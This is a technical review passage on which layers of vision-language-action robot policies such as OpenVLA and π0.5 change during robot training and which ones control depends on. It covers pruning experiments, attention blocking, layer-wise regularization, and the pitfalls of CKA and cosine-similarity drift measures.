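Xu and colleagues tuned the encoder and projector separately on the camera data in two policies. In X-VLA, tuning the encoder alone gave the full gain of 69.4 points, while tuning the projector alone gave 36.5 points and reduced success with reworded instructions by 13.3. In OpenVLA-OFT, tuning the projector alone gave 33.8 of the 39.3 points. This adaptation therefore required changes to X-VLA's encoder but hardly any to OpenVLA-OFT's encoders.

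Scaling the visual weight changes to 75% of their full size removed X-VLA's average loss in the other conditions and kept 59.8 points of its gain. With the same scaling, OpenVLA-OFT kept 36.9 points of its gain, and its average change in the other conditions rose from +1.4 to +2.3.

The researchers also tried a penalty meant to keep the projector's output close to the original, especially for features that strongly affect the action. It worked well for X-VLA, which kept a gain of 62.7 points and improved by 1.2 on average elsewhere. OpenVLA-OFT gained only 13.6 points and lost 23.1 elsewhere. Everything after the projector was frozen, so OpenVLA-OFT would have behaved as before if its features had stayed the same. The penalty must have failed to preserve them, so this result is not good evidence that preserving visual features harms a policy. The penalty may have failed because both policies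 used the same penalty weight, although the effect of a squared difference depends on the scale of each model's features.

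## Whether the layers that change most are the ones control depends on

The layers that change most during robot training are not necessarily the ones the robot relies on most. A layer may change little because the VLM already computed what the policy needs, and another may change a lot without affecting how the arm moves. Researchers have tested whether change and reliance are linked by deleting parts of trained policies, blocking attention inside them and restricting which parts training can change. In the language decoders of OpenVLA and π0.5, deleting the attention heads and MLP channels that changed least does far more harm than deleting those that changed most. The reverse is true in OpenVLA's DINOv2 encoder, where deleting the attention heads that changed most does more harm.

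### Deleting a component or undoing its change

Suppose two components each add one number to the robot's action. Training moves the first number from 10 to 10.1 and the second from 0.1 to 0.2, relative changes of 1% and 100%. Deleting the first component lowers the action by 10.1, and deleting the second lowers it by 0.2. Resetting either one to its old value lowers the action by 0.1.

More generally, let $S(W)$ be the policy's success when one component has weights $W$ and everything else stays as trained. If the component started at $W_0$ and training added $\Delta$, the two tests measure

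$$S(W_0 + \Delta) - S(0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(W_0 + \Delta) - S(W_0).$$

The first test, deletion, removes everything the component does, including what it already did in the VLM. The second isolates what robot training added, so it is the better test of whether the change matters. The deletion and blocking experiments below are all closer to the first test, so they can show that the robot needs a component, but not that it needs robot training's changes to that component.

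### Pruning by weight change

Zhang and colleagues ranked heads and channels by relative weight change, deleted those at either the top or the bottom of the ranking, and ran the policy without retraining. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Spatial, where the intact models score 84.7% (OpenVLA) and 98.8% (π0.5).

| Model | Units | Share deleted | Success without the most-changed | Success without the least-changed |
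|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Llama 2 heads | 12.5% | 84.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | Llama 2 MLP channels | 20% | 72.0% | 2.7% |
| OpenVLA | DINOv2 heads | 12.5% | 1.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA | DINOv2 MLP channels | 20% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | SigLIP heads | 12.5% | 83.4% | 80.7% |
| OpenVLA | SigLIP MLP channels | 20% | 75.1% | 81.7% |
| π0.5 | Gemma heads | 20% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | Gemma MLP channels | 50% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
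| π0.5 | SigLIP heads | 20% | 90.0% | 55.0% |
| π0.5 | SigLIP MLP channels | 50% | 95.0% | 15.0% |

π0.5 kept nearly all its success without half of its decoder's MLP channels, as long as they were the ones that had changed most. The other three LIBERO suites show the same patterns for both models. π0 behaved similarly on five tasks from another simulator, RoboTwin 2.0. Deleting the most-changed 10% of its decoder's MLP channels lowered average success from 56.0% to 47.4%, while deleting the least-changed 10% lowered it to 10.6%.

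When the researchers deleted a random 20% of the channels in OpenVLA's decoder, success fell to 12.2%. In the same comparison, success was 76.3% after they deleted the most-changed channels and 1.5% after they deleted the least-changed ones, so the most-changed channels matter less than average and the least-changed ones matter more. The second row of the table gives slightly different figures for what looks like the same test, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

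The denominator problem may explain part of this, since many of the most-changed channels may have had small weights to begin with. Deleting the channels with the smallest original weights would test this, but the study doesn't include that control. Weight size can't easily explain the result for the DINOv2 heads, however, where deleting the most-changed eighth stops the robot almost completely. Zhang and colleagues describe functional importance as "highly path-dependent", but that doesn't explain the reversal.

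OpenVLA also depends on its two vision encoders to different degrees. SigLIP's MLP channels generally changed more than DINOv2's, yet OpenVLA still succeeded 70.0% of the time with all of SigLIP's MLP channels deleted, and 47.0% with all of its attention heads deleted. Deleting only the fifth of DINOv2's channels that changed least reduced success to zero.

The text's description of the projector results doesn't match the table. According to the text, OpenVLA collapses at every deletion ratio from 20% to 50%, whichever channels are deleted. But at 20%, the table shows 84.5% success without the most-changed channels and 78.5% without the least-changed ones, so the model doesn't collapse. At 30%, the scores are 0.0% and 54.0%, so the most-changed channels matter much more at that ratio. Both scores reach zero only at 50%.

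These tests delete heads and channels rather than whole layers. The algorithm ranks units across all the layers of a module, so the two deleted sets may come from different depths. Judging by OpenVLA's weight map, the least-changed decoder channels are probably mostly in layers 1 to 23, and the most-changed ones mostly in layer 0 and layers 24 to 31. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many units they deleted from each layer. The collapse could therefore mean that control depends on stable channels in every layer, or that it depends on the middle layers, which happen to be stable. Deleting the same share of units from every layer would distinguish between these explanations.

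The ranking is still useful for compression. Zhang and colleagues used the results to design a pruning scheme that mostly deletes the most-changed units, with exceptions such as OpenVLA's DINOv2 heads. A medium setting shrinks π0.5 from 3.6 to 2.8 billion parameters and lowers its average LIBERO success from 96.9% to 89.0%. For OpenVLA, the same setting lowers the average from 76.5% to 62.3%. The researchers compare that 62.3% with 1.0% for an established pruning method, but the 1.0% covers only LIBERO's long tasks, on which their own scheme scores 39.0%.

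### Recovery after pruning

Even if a trained policy fails without certain channels, fine-tuning may let the remaining channels take over their role. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned OpenVLA models with LoRA for 10,000 steps and tested them again on LIBERO-Spatial.

| MLP channels deleted from the decoder | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Least-changed 20% | 1.5% | 86.5% |
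| Random 20% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Most-changed 20% | 76.3% | 85.8% |
| Least-changed 80% | 0.0% | 76.4% |
| Random 80% | 0.0% | 77.6% |
| Most-changed 80% | 0.0% | 80.7% |

When 20% of the channels were removed, the choice of channels made no difference after fine-tuning. The researchers argue that retraining hides bad choices about what to delete, because the remaining weights take over the lost functions. So control can depend on a layer in one trained policy but not in the next policy trained from it, and experiments that retrain after removing layers cannot show whether the original policy used those layers.

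### Attention blocking in π0.5 and OpenVLA

Shi and colleagues blocked chosen attention links without changing the model's weights. They added a large negative number to the links' attention scores, so the softmax gave those links almost no attention. The table gives average success over four LIBERO suites, with 200 episodes per suite, when they blocked a link in every layer.

| Blocked link | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
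|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 70.5% |
| From actions to images | 1.0% | 23.4% |
| From actions to text | 83.1% | 0.0% |
| Between images and text (π0.5), or to images before the actions begin (OpenVLA) | 40.0% | 0.0% |

They conclude that π0.5 depends mainly on a route from images to actions, while OpenVLA needs both images and the prompt. OpenVLA's text positions also carry visual information, so blocking them cuts off both language and visual information, and the resulting 0.0% does not measure its use of language alone.

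The same caution applies to π0.5. Hiding only the instruction words from its action expert lowered average success by just 1.3 points, but the image positions may still have carried the instruction. Blocking the exchange between images and text lowered success on LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks differ in their goals, from 96.0% to 11.5%. π0.5 therefore seems to use the instruction, at least partly through the image positions.

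Shi and colleagues also applied the blocks around one layer at a time to find out which depths matter. On LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks, π0.5's success fell from 93.5% to 4% when they blocked the action expert's access to images at the most vulnerable layer. Blocking its access to text had little effect at any depth. In OpenVLA, blocking access to text, or to images before the actions begin, reduced success to zero at several layers. The researchers describe a narrow bottleneck in π0.5 and broader vulnerable regions in OpenVLA.

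The bottleneck may span more than one layer. Shi and colleagues blocked one, three, five or seven neighboring layers, because information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual stream. They cite plots for the other three suites as showing the same pattern, and those plots use seven-layer windows. If the 4% also comes from a seven-layer window, the block covered 39% of π0.5's decoder. The same window covers 22% of OpenVLA's, so the two models' results would not be directly comparable.

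The bottleneck probably doesn't coincide with the layers whose weights changed most. In π0.5, those are layers 1 to 9, while a separate attention analysis found the strongest link between images and actions at layer 14. If the bottleneck is centered there, even a seven-layer window would cover only layers 11 to 17. The weights in layers 10 to 17 also changed, only somewhat less than those in layers 1 to 9.

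The comparison is even weaker for OpenVLA, because its vulnerable regions are broad and could easily include some of its most-changed layers by chance. Plotting the drop in success against the weight change, with one point per layer, would be a fairer test. It would still cover only attention, though the MLPs changed too.

Blocking can also cause failures that have little to do with missing information. When Shi and colleagues blocked the exchange between images and text, π0.5 failed every LIBERO-10 episode. When they also hid the text from the action expert, success rose to 71.5%. The text positions probably hurt the expert's performance because, without information from the image, their activations were unlike anything in training. A collapse when one layer is blocked could likewise come from abnormal activations. Shi and colleagues describe their blocks as tests of necessity under one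 particular intervention, and suggest restoring activations as a complementary test.

### Change and importance in language models

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared how much each layer changed with its causal importance. They fully fine-tuned the language models GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each task. The tasks involved only text, not images or robot actions.

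They measured change by how far each layer's attention patterns moved during fine-tuning. For importance, they used edge attribution patching, which scores each connection from a component $u$ to a later component $v$:

$$S_{u \to v} = \left|\, \mathbb{E}_x \left\langle \nabla_{a_v} L(x),\ a_v(x) - a_v(x') \right\rangle \right|.$$

Here $x$ is a normal input and $x'$ is a corrupted copy, for example a film review with "tedious" masked out. $L$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The difference $a_v(x) - a_v(x')$ is how much the signal reaching $v$ changes when $u$ processes the corrupted input. Multiplying it by the gradient estimates the effect on $L$ without a separate experiment for each connection. The researchers kept the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up their scores by layer.

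The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones for control. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while attention change was spread more evenly. A separate comparison using CKA found that representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Li and colleagues describe change and importance as "only weakly correlated", but they give no correlation coefficient for the two, so the strength of the relationship is hard to judge.

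The importance scores look sound. Replacing the signals on the top 400 connections with those from corrupted inputs lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. But like deletion, the scores reflect everything a component does in the fine-tuned model, including what it could do before fine-tuning. A component that already handled sentiment well could score high without changing.

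The study is relevant partly because Llama-2-7B belongs to the same family as OpenVLA's decoder. The result may not carry over to robots, though, because a robot policy has to learn a new kind of output, while a language model fine-tuned on film reviews can already produce the words it needs.

Li and colleagues also froze the components that were important for two different tasks, fine-tuned the rest on one task and tested the model on the other. In the nine combinations they report, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than with full fine-tuning. This suggests that changing important components can damage other abilities, but they compare the method only with full fine-tuning, and freezing the same number of unimportant components might also have helped.

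### Holding early layers close to the VLM

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, built a training method on an ordering of layers. It holds the first layers of the vision encoder closest to their old weights and gradually frees the later ones. The order runs from DINOv2 through SigLIP and the projector to the end of the language decoder. If there are $n$ layers in this order, layer $k$ gets the strength

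$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{n-1}\right),$$

which falls from $\lambda_{\max}$ at the first layer to zero at the last. New parts such as the action head train freely.

After each ordinary training step, the method can pull a layer's weights $\tilde{\theta}$ part of the way back towards the old weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta = \tilde{\theta} - \lambda_k\, r\,(\tilde{\theta} - \theta_0), \qquad r = \frac{\max(0,\ \gamma_{\text{new}} - \gamma_{\text{old}})}{\gamma_{\text{new}}},$$

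where $\gamma_{\text{old}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{new}}$ are the distances from $\theta_0$ before and after the step. Suppose a step takes a layer from a distance of 1.00 to 1.10. With $\lambda_k = 1$ the method returns it to 1.00, with 0.5 to 1.05, and with 0 it stays at 1.10. The pull applies only when the current gradient also points back towards the old weights.

Huang and colleagues derived the order from freezing tests on two small policies, both trained directly from a VLM. The table lists success on familiar tasks first, then under new conditions.

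| Training | MiniVLA-OFT on Simpler | VLA-Adapter on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing frozen | 13.5% / 8.9% | 83.0% / 2.5% |
| DINOv2 frozen | 30.5% / 33.6% | 89.0% / 3.0% |
| SigLIP frozen | 31.0% / 29.7% | 73.0% / 1.0% |
| Both encoders frozen | 20.0% / 15.0% | 92.0% / 2.3% |
| Early language layers frozen | 0.0% / 2.2% | 91.0% / 4.5% |
| All language layers frozen | 0.0% / 1.2% | 29.0% / 1.5% |
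| MAPS | 30.0% / 35.8% | 88.0% / 4.75% |

In conference slides on *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank DINOv2 as needing the most protection, followed by SigLIP, the early language layers and then the late ones. Ranking DINOv2 above SigLIP has some support, because freezing DINOv2 did better than freezing SigLIP in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the other. But other policies did much worse with a frozen vision encoder, so freezing doesn't always help.

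Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the late language layers drive performance has less support. Freezing the early language layers helped VLA-Adapter but reduced MiniVLA-OFT's score to zero on familiar tasks, an inconsistency they acknowledge. Their table also has no test that freezes the late layers and trains the early ones, so the results show that the language decoder has to change, but not that the change has to be in its late layers.

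MAPS gave MiniVLA-OFT large gains. On a physical arm, with 40 trials per group, success rose from 40.0% to 72.5% on familiar tasks and from 22.5% to 52.5% on altered ones. The larger OpenVLA-OFT improved under new conditions on Simpler, from 8.7% to 17.1%, but hardly at all on LIBERO. Freezing DINOv2 in MiniVLA-OFT worked about as well as MAPS on Simpler, so most of MiniVLA-OFT's gain there may come from protecting that one encoder.

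To test the schedule, the researchers trained VLA-Adapter with the same strength for every layer. At a strength of 0.5, the constant version succeeded on 80% of familiar tasks and 1.5% of new ones, compared with 88% and 4.75% for the linear schedule. With ten trials per task, the results on new tasks amount to 6 successes against 19 in 400 trials. Another of their tables lists a uniform version at 88% and 2.3%. Its scores on all five suites exactly match those of the linear schedule at strength 3, so one of the rows may be mislabeled.

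The most important control missing from the scheduler comparison is the reverse order, with late layers held tightly and early ones free. A constant strength of 0.5 also restrains the network twice as much on average as a linear schedule that falls from 0.5 to zero. That difference can't fully explain the linear schedule's advantage, since linear schedules with maximum strengths of 2 and 3 restrain the network more on average than the constant version and still beat it. But the advantage could come from leaving the last few layers almost free, and the order of the others might not matter.

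After training with MAPS, DINOv2's weights have changed least and the language layers' weights most. The training schedule causes this pattern, so it does not show where change would concentrate without the schedule. MAPS does show that a policy can control a robot, and sometimes generalize better, when its early visual layers change little. Together with the pruning tests, this makes DINOv2 a good example of a component that can be essential to control without having to change much, although the two studies used different policies.

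### Removing layers before fine-tuning

*Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) describes a method that deletes whole layers from an existing VLA and then fine-tunes what remains. It chooses them by the CKA between each layer's output and that of the layer before:

$$s_l = \mathrm{CKA}(H_{l-1},\, H_l).$$

A score near 1 means layer $l$ hardly alters the geometry of its input. The method groups neighboring layers with high scores, always keeps the first layer of each group and deletes the most redundant of the rest. Both sets of activations come from the same checkpoint, so the score measures how much a layer changes its input, not how much training changed the layer. A layer could score 0.99 in both the VLM and the VLA and still have very different weights in each.

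For π0, the method removed six of the 18 layers (1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9), along with the matching layers of the action expert. After fine-tuning, the shortened model averaged 93.9% success on LIBERO, compared with 94.6% for the full model. Success on the long tasks fell from 90.0% to 86.4%. With only a tenth of the LIBERO training data, the shortened model outperformed the full one, 84.6% to 77.7%. The researchers suggest that a smaller model overfits less.

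All six deleted layers fall within layers 1 to 9, where π0.5's weights changed most (only five do if the paper numbers layers from 1). π0 and π0.5 have the same decoder architecture, so a policy may be able to learn to do without heavily changed layers. But no published map shows where π0's own weights changed, and other layers may have taken over the deleted layers' function during fine-tuning, as happened in the pruned OpenVLA models. Testing the shortened π0 before fine-tuning would show how much the original policy relied on those layers.

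In the paper's experiments, choosing layers by CKA gave more stable results than choosing them at random or keeping only the earliest ones. This supports using CKA to decide which layers to delete before retraining. It provides little evidence about which layers should change when a VLM becomes a VLA, because the models had already been through robot training.

### Tuning selected attention heads

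Another approach keeps every layer but trains only a few attention heads. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (Mitra, Luo and colleagues, 2025) chooses these heads by their relevance to the new task, not by how much they changed during earlier training.

If a policy learns a task this way, the selected heads were sufficient for the adaptation, but other heads might have worked too. The pruning results suggest that full fine-tuning might not have changed the selected heads most. In OpenVLA's decoder, the heads whose removal hurt the robot's performance most were among those that ordinary training changed least, so choosing heads by importance could mean training heads that full fine-tuning would barely change. Training an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers would show whether the choice of heads matters.

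## Why the measurements disagree

Studies differ on whether robot training changes a decoder most in its early, middle or last layers. The table compares their results. Zhang and colleagues measured the weights, Shi and colleagues computed the layer-averaged CKA scores, and Hackett and colleagues probed for depth. Dalal and colleagues studied VLA-Adapter, Grant and colleagues compared OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT, and Chembu and colleagues examined the driving models.

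| Model pair | True base? | Training route | Metric | Tokens and inputs | Where change peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic → OpenVLA | Yes | Action tokens | Relative weight change | None needed | Layer 0 and layers 24–31 of 32 |
| PaliGemma → π0.5 | Yes | Action tokens, then flow matching | Relative weight change | None needed | Layers 1–9 of 18 |
| The same two pairs | Yes | As above, then LIBERO | CKA averaged over layers | Image and text averages on LIBERO | Depth unknown; images in OpenVLA, text in π0.5 |
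| Prismatic-Qwen2.5 → VLA-Adapter | Yes | Regression head that reads every layer | CKA | Text tokens | Last layers of 24 |
| OpenVLA → OpenVLA-OFT | No, both are VLAs | New regression head | Cosine of average activations | LIBERO images | Last layers of 32, smaller peak at layer 0 |
| Cosmos-Reason-2 → Alpamayo-1.5 | Yes | Reasoning text and a diffusion expert | CKA | Questions about traffic scenes | Layers 5–23 of 36 |
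| Qwen3-VL-8B → OpenREAD | Yes | Text answers and paths | CKA | Questions about traffic scenes | Rises with depth, but small on most questions |
| Molmo2-ER → MolmoAct2 | Yes | Action tokens, then flow matching | Depth probe | Image tokens on LIBERO | Layers 28–35 of 36 |

Seven of these comparisons show at which depth the change occurs. In five, the late layers are among those that change most, and the exceptions are π0.5 and Alpamayo-1.5. But those five comparisons use four different measures, and one of the five compares two VLAs.

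The choice of metric can't explain every conflict. Zhang and colleagues applied the same formula to OpenVLA and π0.5 and found nearly opposite patterns, though the denominators may account for part of the contrast. Chembu and colleagues also used the same metric and questions for both driving models. No pair in the table has both a weight map and a layer-by-layer drift curve, so it is unclear whether the two kinds of measurement would agree for the same model.

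### Outliers, dominant directions and averages

A few extreme activations can determine a CKA score. For example, suppose a single feature is measured on 101 inputs before and after training. On 100 of the inputs, its values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between the two checkpoints. On the last input, its value is 30 in both. CKA is then 0.81, but it would be 0 without the last input.

An outlier can also make a small change look large. Suppose that training leaves the values for 100 of 101 inputs unchanged and moves the value for the other from 0 to 30. CKA then falls from 1 to 0.10.

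Hackett and colleagues found a spike in the MLP outputs at layer 16 of both Molmo2-ER and MolmoAct2. They attribute it to massive activations, a small number of values far larger than the others. If two checkpoints share these values, and the values vary between inputs, CKA will overstate how much of the rest of the representation survived.

Dominant directions can cause the same two errors. A shared one may hide losses, as in Alpamayo-1.5's last layers. For the opposite error, take 100 independent features of equal variance and let training make one of them ten times larger. Then

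$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{99 + 10^2}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{99 + 10^4}} \approx 0.20.$$

A linear probe could still read all 100 features perfectly. Chembu and colleagues are therefore wrong that a high CKA distance must mean that two layers "genuinely encode different information". VLA-Adapter's CKA of 0.34 at layer 24 could also come partly from growth in a few directions, but the policy answers questions about photographs poorly, which shows that the change mattered.

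VLA-Adapter's score of 0.34 also lacks a baseline. With 1,000 inputs, unrelated activations of its decoder's width could score up to about 0.47. Without knowing how many directions the activations use, it is hard to tell whether some of the old geometry survived or almost none.

*What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026) compares image encoders with text models and reports a calibrated value next to each CKA score, based on shuffling the text inputs 200 times. Researchers could calibrate drift scores the same way by shuffling the inputs of one checkpoint. This would correct for sample size but not for an outlier shared by both checkpoints, because shuffling usually separates the two extreme values and so gives a low baseline. Recomputing CKA without the most extreme inputs and the strongest directions would address the outlier.

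Grant and colleagues' cosine similarities have a different weakness, because they compare averages over many images. Suppose that each activation consists of a part common to all images, with length 10, and a part specific to the image, with length 2. Training leaves the common part alone and replaces every specific part with an unrelated one. For a single image, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 2^2} \approx 0.96.$$

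Averaging over 50 unrelated images shrinks the squared length of the image-specific part from 4 to 0.08, while that of the shared part stays at 100. The cosine similarity between the averages before and after training is then 100/100.08, or about 0.999, even though everything that distinguishes one image from another has changed.

The high cosine similarities between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT in layers 1 to 15 show that the models' average activations across images are nearly identical, but not that the two models represent individual images in the same way. CKA subtracts the average before comparing activations, so it ignores constant shifts. Such a shift could account for the entire drop in cosine similarity at layer 31, which makes the drop weak support for the late CKA drift in VLA-Adapter. Computing the cosine similarity for each image after subtracting the average would make the two results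 easier to compare.

### Few distinct instructions

Even a comparison on all four main LIBERO suites covers only 40 tasks, so using thousands of frames adds variety to the images but hardly any to the instructions.

If text activations depended only on the instruction, 1,000 frames from one suite would contain only ten distinct text inputs. CKA between two unrelated sets of activations, each varying equally in 50 directions, would be about 0.05 with 1,000 distinct instructions, 0.56 with 40 and 0.83 with ten. A small set of instructions can therefore make text representations look well preserved when they are not.

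This casts doubt on Shi and colleagues' conclusion that OpenVLA preserved its text representations. It doesn't explain the text drift in π0.5, because the bias works in the other direction. In both models, text positions also take in information from the image, which adds variety and should reduce the bias. Dalal and colleagues overlook the image's contribution when they treat text-token CKA as a direct measure of how well language understanding survives.

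The instructions also cover a narrow range of meanings. LIBERO-Spatial keeps the same objects and changes their layout, so it can't show whether robot training altered the representations of most nouns, or of words that never appear in robot tasks. LIBERO-Plus varies the wording more, for example by describing a plate as a flat surface for holding food. A better test would combine such rewordings with ordinary captions and vary the text while keeping the image fixed.

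Two studies of the same checkpoints could also find different amounts of drift only because they used different mixes of images from the LIBERO suites. Grachev and colleagues found that LIBERO fine-tuning made the main directions of variation in image features depend less on the suite, and hence on the scene, in all eight backbones they examined. A CKA score computed on frames from all four suites would include this change, while a score computed on a single suite would mostly exclude it.

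The measured change in a layer can depend heavily on the test questions. In the last ten layers of OpenREAD, a driving model, CKA distance is about 19 times as large on counterfactual questions as on discovery questions, although the weights are the same.

### Drift inherited from earlier layers

Activation drift can rise with depth even if training changes every layer equally, as in the scalar example in the opening section. To separate a layer's own change from what it inherits, let $f_l$ be the old version of layer $l$ and $\tilde f_l$ the new one, with old input $h$ and new input $\tilde h$. The difference between their outputs splits into two parts:

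$$\tilde f_l(\tilde h) - f_l(h) = \underbrace{\tilde f_l(h) - f_l(h)}_{\text{own change}} + \underbrace{\tilde f_l(\tilde h) - \tilde f_l(h)}_{\text{inherited drift}}.$$

The first part is the same-input comparison from the opening section. Repeating that comparison with the new activations $\tilde h$ as the shared input is also useful, because a layer's change may affect them differently from the original activations.

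A checkpoint-swapping test would apply the same idea to groups of layers. VLA-Adapter is a convenient model for it, because its training put LoRA adapters on all layers, and experimenters can switch these on and off. They could build two hybrids, both with the VLM's original vision encoder and projector:

| Hybrid | Layers 1–18 | Layers 19–24 | Low CKA at layer 24 would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
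| A | VLA | VLM | Drift inherited from earlier layers |
| B | VLM | VLA | Change in the late layers themselves |

If both hybrids drift strongly, either group of layers can cause the drift on its own. If neither does, the drift depends on the two groups together, or on the vision encoder and projector. Testing the hybrids on questions about photographs would also show whether restoring the last layers recovers the VLM's lost accuracy, as Dalal and colleagues' explanation implies.

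The main risk is that a hybrid's layers fail only because they receive activations unlike those they were trained on. Moving the boundary between old and new layers one step at a time would help detect this, since a sudden jump at every boundary would suggest a mismatch between checkpoints.

*ViT-AdaLA* (Li, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the attention blocks of image encoders with a kind of attention that needs less compute. It first trained each replacement to copy the original block's output, always using the original network's activations as input. The remaining errors looked small in isolation but accumulated across layers when all the replacements ran together, so a second training stage matched the whole network's final features to those of the original. These errors come from approximating attention rather than from learning a new task, so the example supports the mechanism but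 does not show how strong it is in a VLA.

Late layers may also appear to change more because their outputs are larger relative to the residual stream, as they are in Molmo2-ER and MolmoAct2. If training changed every MLP output in those models by 10% of its size, the change would be 0.01% to 0.1% of the stream in each early layer and nearly 1% in each late layer. A drift curve would then rise steeply at the end even though every MLP changed by the same proportion.

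Drift inherited from earlier layers could account for much of the rise in VLA-Adapter and OpenREAD, where CKA falls gradually from early to late layers. It explains Alpamayo-1.5 poorly, because that model's similarity to the VLM recovers after the middle layers. It cannot explain the weight maps, which contain no activations. In MolmoAct2, deleting the last three MLP outputs made scene depth easier to decode, so at least part of the late loss of depth information arises in those layers.

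### How the action loss reaches the decoder

The measurements may also disagree because the action loss reaches the decoder's layers by different paths. When a policy outputs action tokens, every prediction has to pass through the last layer, which may force the late layers to change. An action expert that reads all the layers can use information from lower layers. None of the studies in the table tested this hypothesis by changing only the path.

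π0.5's expert reads only keys and values, so in the last layer the flow-matching loss can train the key and value matrices but not the query matrix, the attention output matrix or the MLP.

Earlier layers can affect the expert through more paths. The output of layer 0's MLP can influence the keys and values of 17 later layers, while the output of layer 16's MLP can influence only those of layer 17. This fits π0.5's weight map, in which layers 1 to 9 changed most. But Adam largely evens out differences in gradient size, so more paths would produce larger weight changes only if they also made the gradients more consistent in direction.

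The published training methods for the four models lead to these paths:

| Model | Losses that can train the last MLP | Losses that cannot | Fit with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Action tokens | None | Partial: late weights changed, but so did layer 0 |
| π0.5 | Action tokens and text | Flow matching | Unclear: early and middle weights changed most |
| VLA-Adapter | Regression, if the head reads each layer's output | None | Poor, unless the late drift is inherited |
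| MolmoAct2 | Action tokens and text | Flow matching | Partial: depth is hardest to read in the last layer |

π0.5 is a weaker case than it first appears. Its long first training stage used action tokens, so by this hypothesis its late layers should have changed a great deal before the expert existed. The captions and questions in that stage may have held those layers closer to the VLM. Alternatively, the second stage may have changed the early layers even more.

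Like π0.5, MolmoAct2 was trained first on action tokens and then with an expert that reads keys and values, yet its clearest loss is in the last layers. The two results come from different measurements, so they don't directly contradict each other. A weight map of MolmoAct2 would show whether the models differ.

VLA-Adapter fits this explanation worst. Its action head reads every layer, so its late layers shouldn't have to produce actions alone, but its text drift is largest there. The checkpoint-swapping test would be especially useful here because it would show whether those layers changed or only received the drift from earlier layers.

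In Ferchau and colleagues' fine-tuned π0, the changes in the last MLP appear to be rounding noise. This is consistent with the claim that gradients from the flow-matching loss can't reach that MLP, but it doesn't show that training on action tokens concentrates change in the late layers.

Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, built policies that would allow a much cleaner test. All of them combine the same family of vision encoders with Qwen2.5 language models, and all were trained on DROID and then LIBERO. They differ in how actions leave the model:

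| Action route | How it uses the language model | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| FAST tokens | Predicts them through the last layer | 57.7% |
| MLP head | Reads hidden states | 79.0% |
| Transformer head with random starting weights | Reads keys and values | 72.7% |
| Transformer head copied from the last language layers | Reads keys and values | 79.8% |

Sun and colleagues studied these policies' success and speed, not where the backbone changed. Their CKA scores compare the weights of the action head with those of the language model, and they warn that the scores don't measure similarity between activations. Comparing each trained backbone with its starting weights, layer by layer, would test the hypothesis directly. If the hypothesis is right, the token policy should have the strongest concentration of change in the late layers, and the last MLP should barely change in the policies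 that read keys and values.

Even then, some of the change would come from learning to handle images, because these policies started from a separate vision encoder and language model rather than a finished VLM. The token policy also succeeds much less often than the others, and a poorly trained policy may change in different layers from a good one. Comparing checkpoints with similar success rates would reduce this problem.

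### Late drift in ordinary fine-tuning

Late layers also change in models that never control a robot. In Li and colleagues' study of fine-tuned language models, CKA showed the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers for all four models and all three types of text task.

Another test was to apply each model's output matrix to its intermediate activations and check how early in the network the right answer could be read. Fine-tuning improved these predictions mostly in the later layers. This is less surprising than the CKA result, because activations in those layers are already close to the form the output matrix takes as input.

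Model size may also explain some of the disagreement. Attention patterns changed by an average KL divergence of about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B but only 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B, where zero means two distributions are identical. If the same holds for robot training, VLA-Adapter's strong drift may be partly due to its small backbone. OpenVLA has the same type of decoder as Llama-2-7B, so the drift measured in VLA-Adapter may overstate the drift in OpenVLA.

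Vision encoders can also show late changes. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) trained the vision encoder of CLIP, an image–text model, on satellite images or pet photographs. The 80 runs covered full fine-tuning and LoRA at four learning rates, with five random seeds per setting.

Xia measured the entropy of attention, which falls as attention concentrates on fewer image patches. At the highest learning rate on pet photographs, full fine-tuning lowered entropy in the last layer, layer 12, by 20.3%, and LoRA lowered it by 11.5%. The largest drops under full fine-tuning were in the later layers. On satellite images, full fine-tuning raised average entropy by 1.8% at the lowest learning rate and lowered it by 4.0% at the highest.

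The learning rate alone can therefore reverse the direction of a measured change. The VLAs in the table differ in learning rate, number of steps and which weights were trained, so some of the differences measured between them may have nothing to do with architecture or robot data. A large loss of general ability is not specific to robot training either. Before fine-tuning, CLIP recognized 60.2% of images from a dataset it had not trained on. After full fine-tuning on satellite images, this fell to an average of 11.3%, compared with 45.1% after LoRA at the same learning rates.

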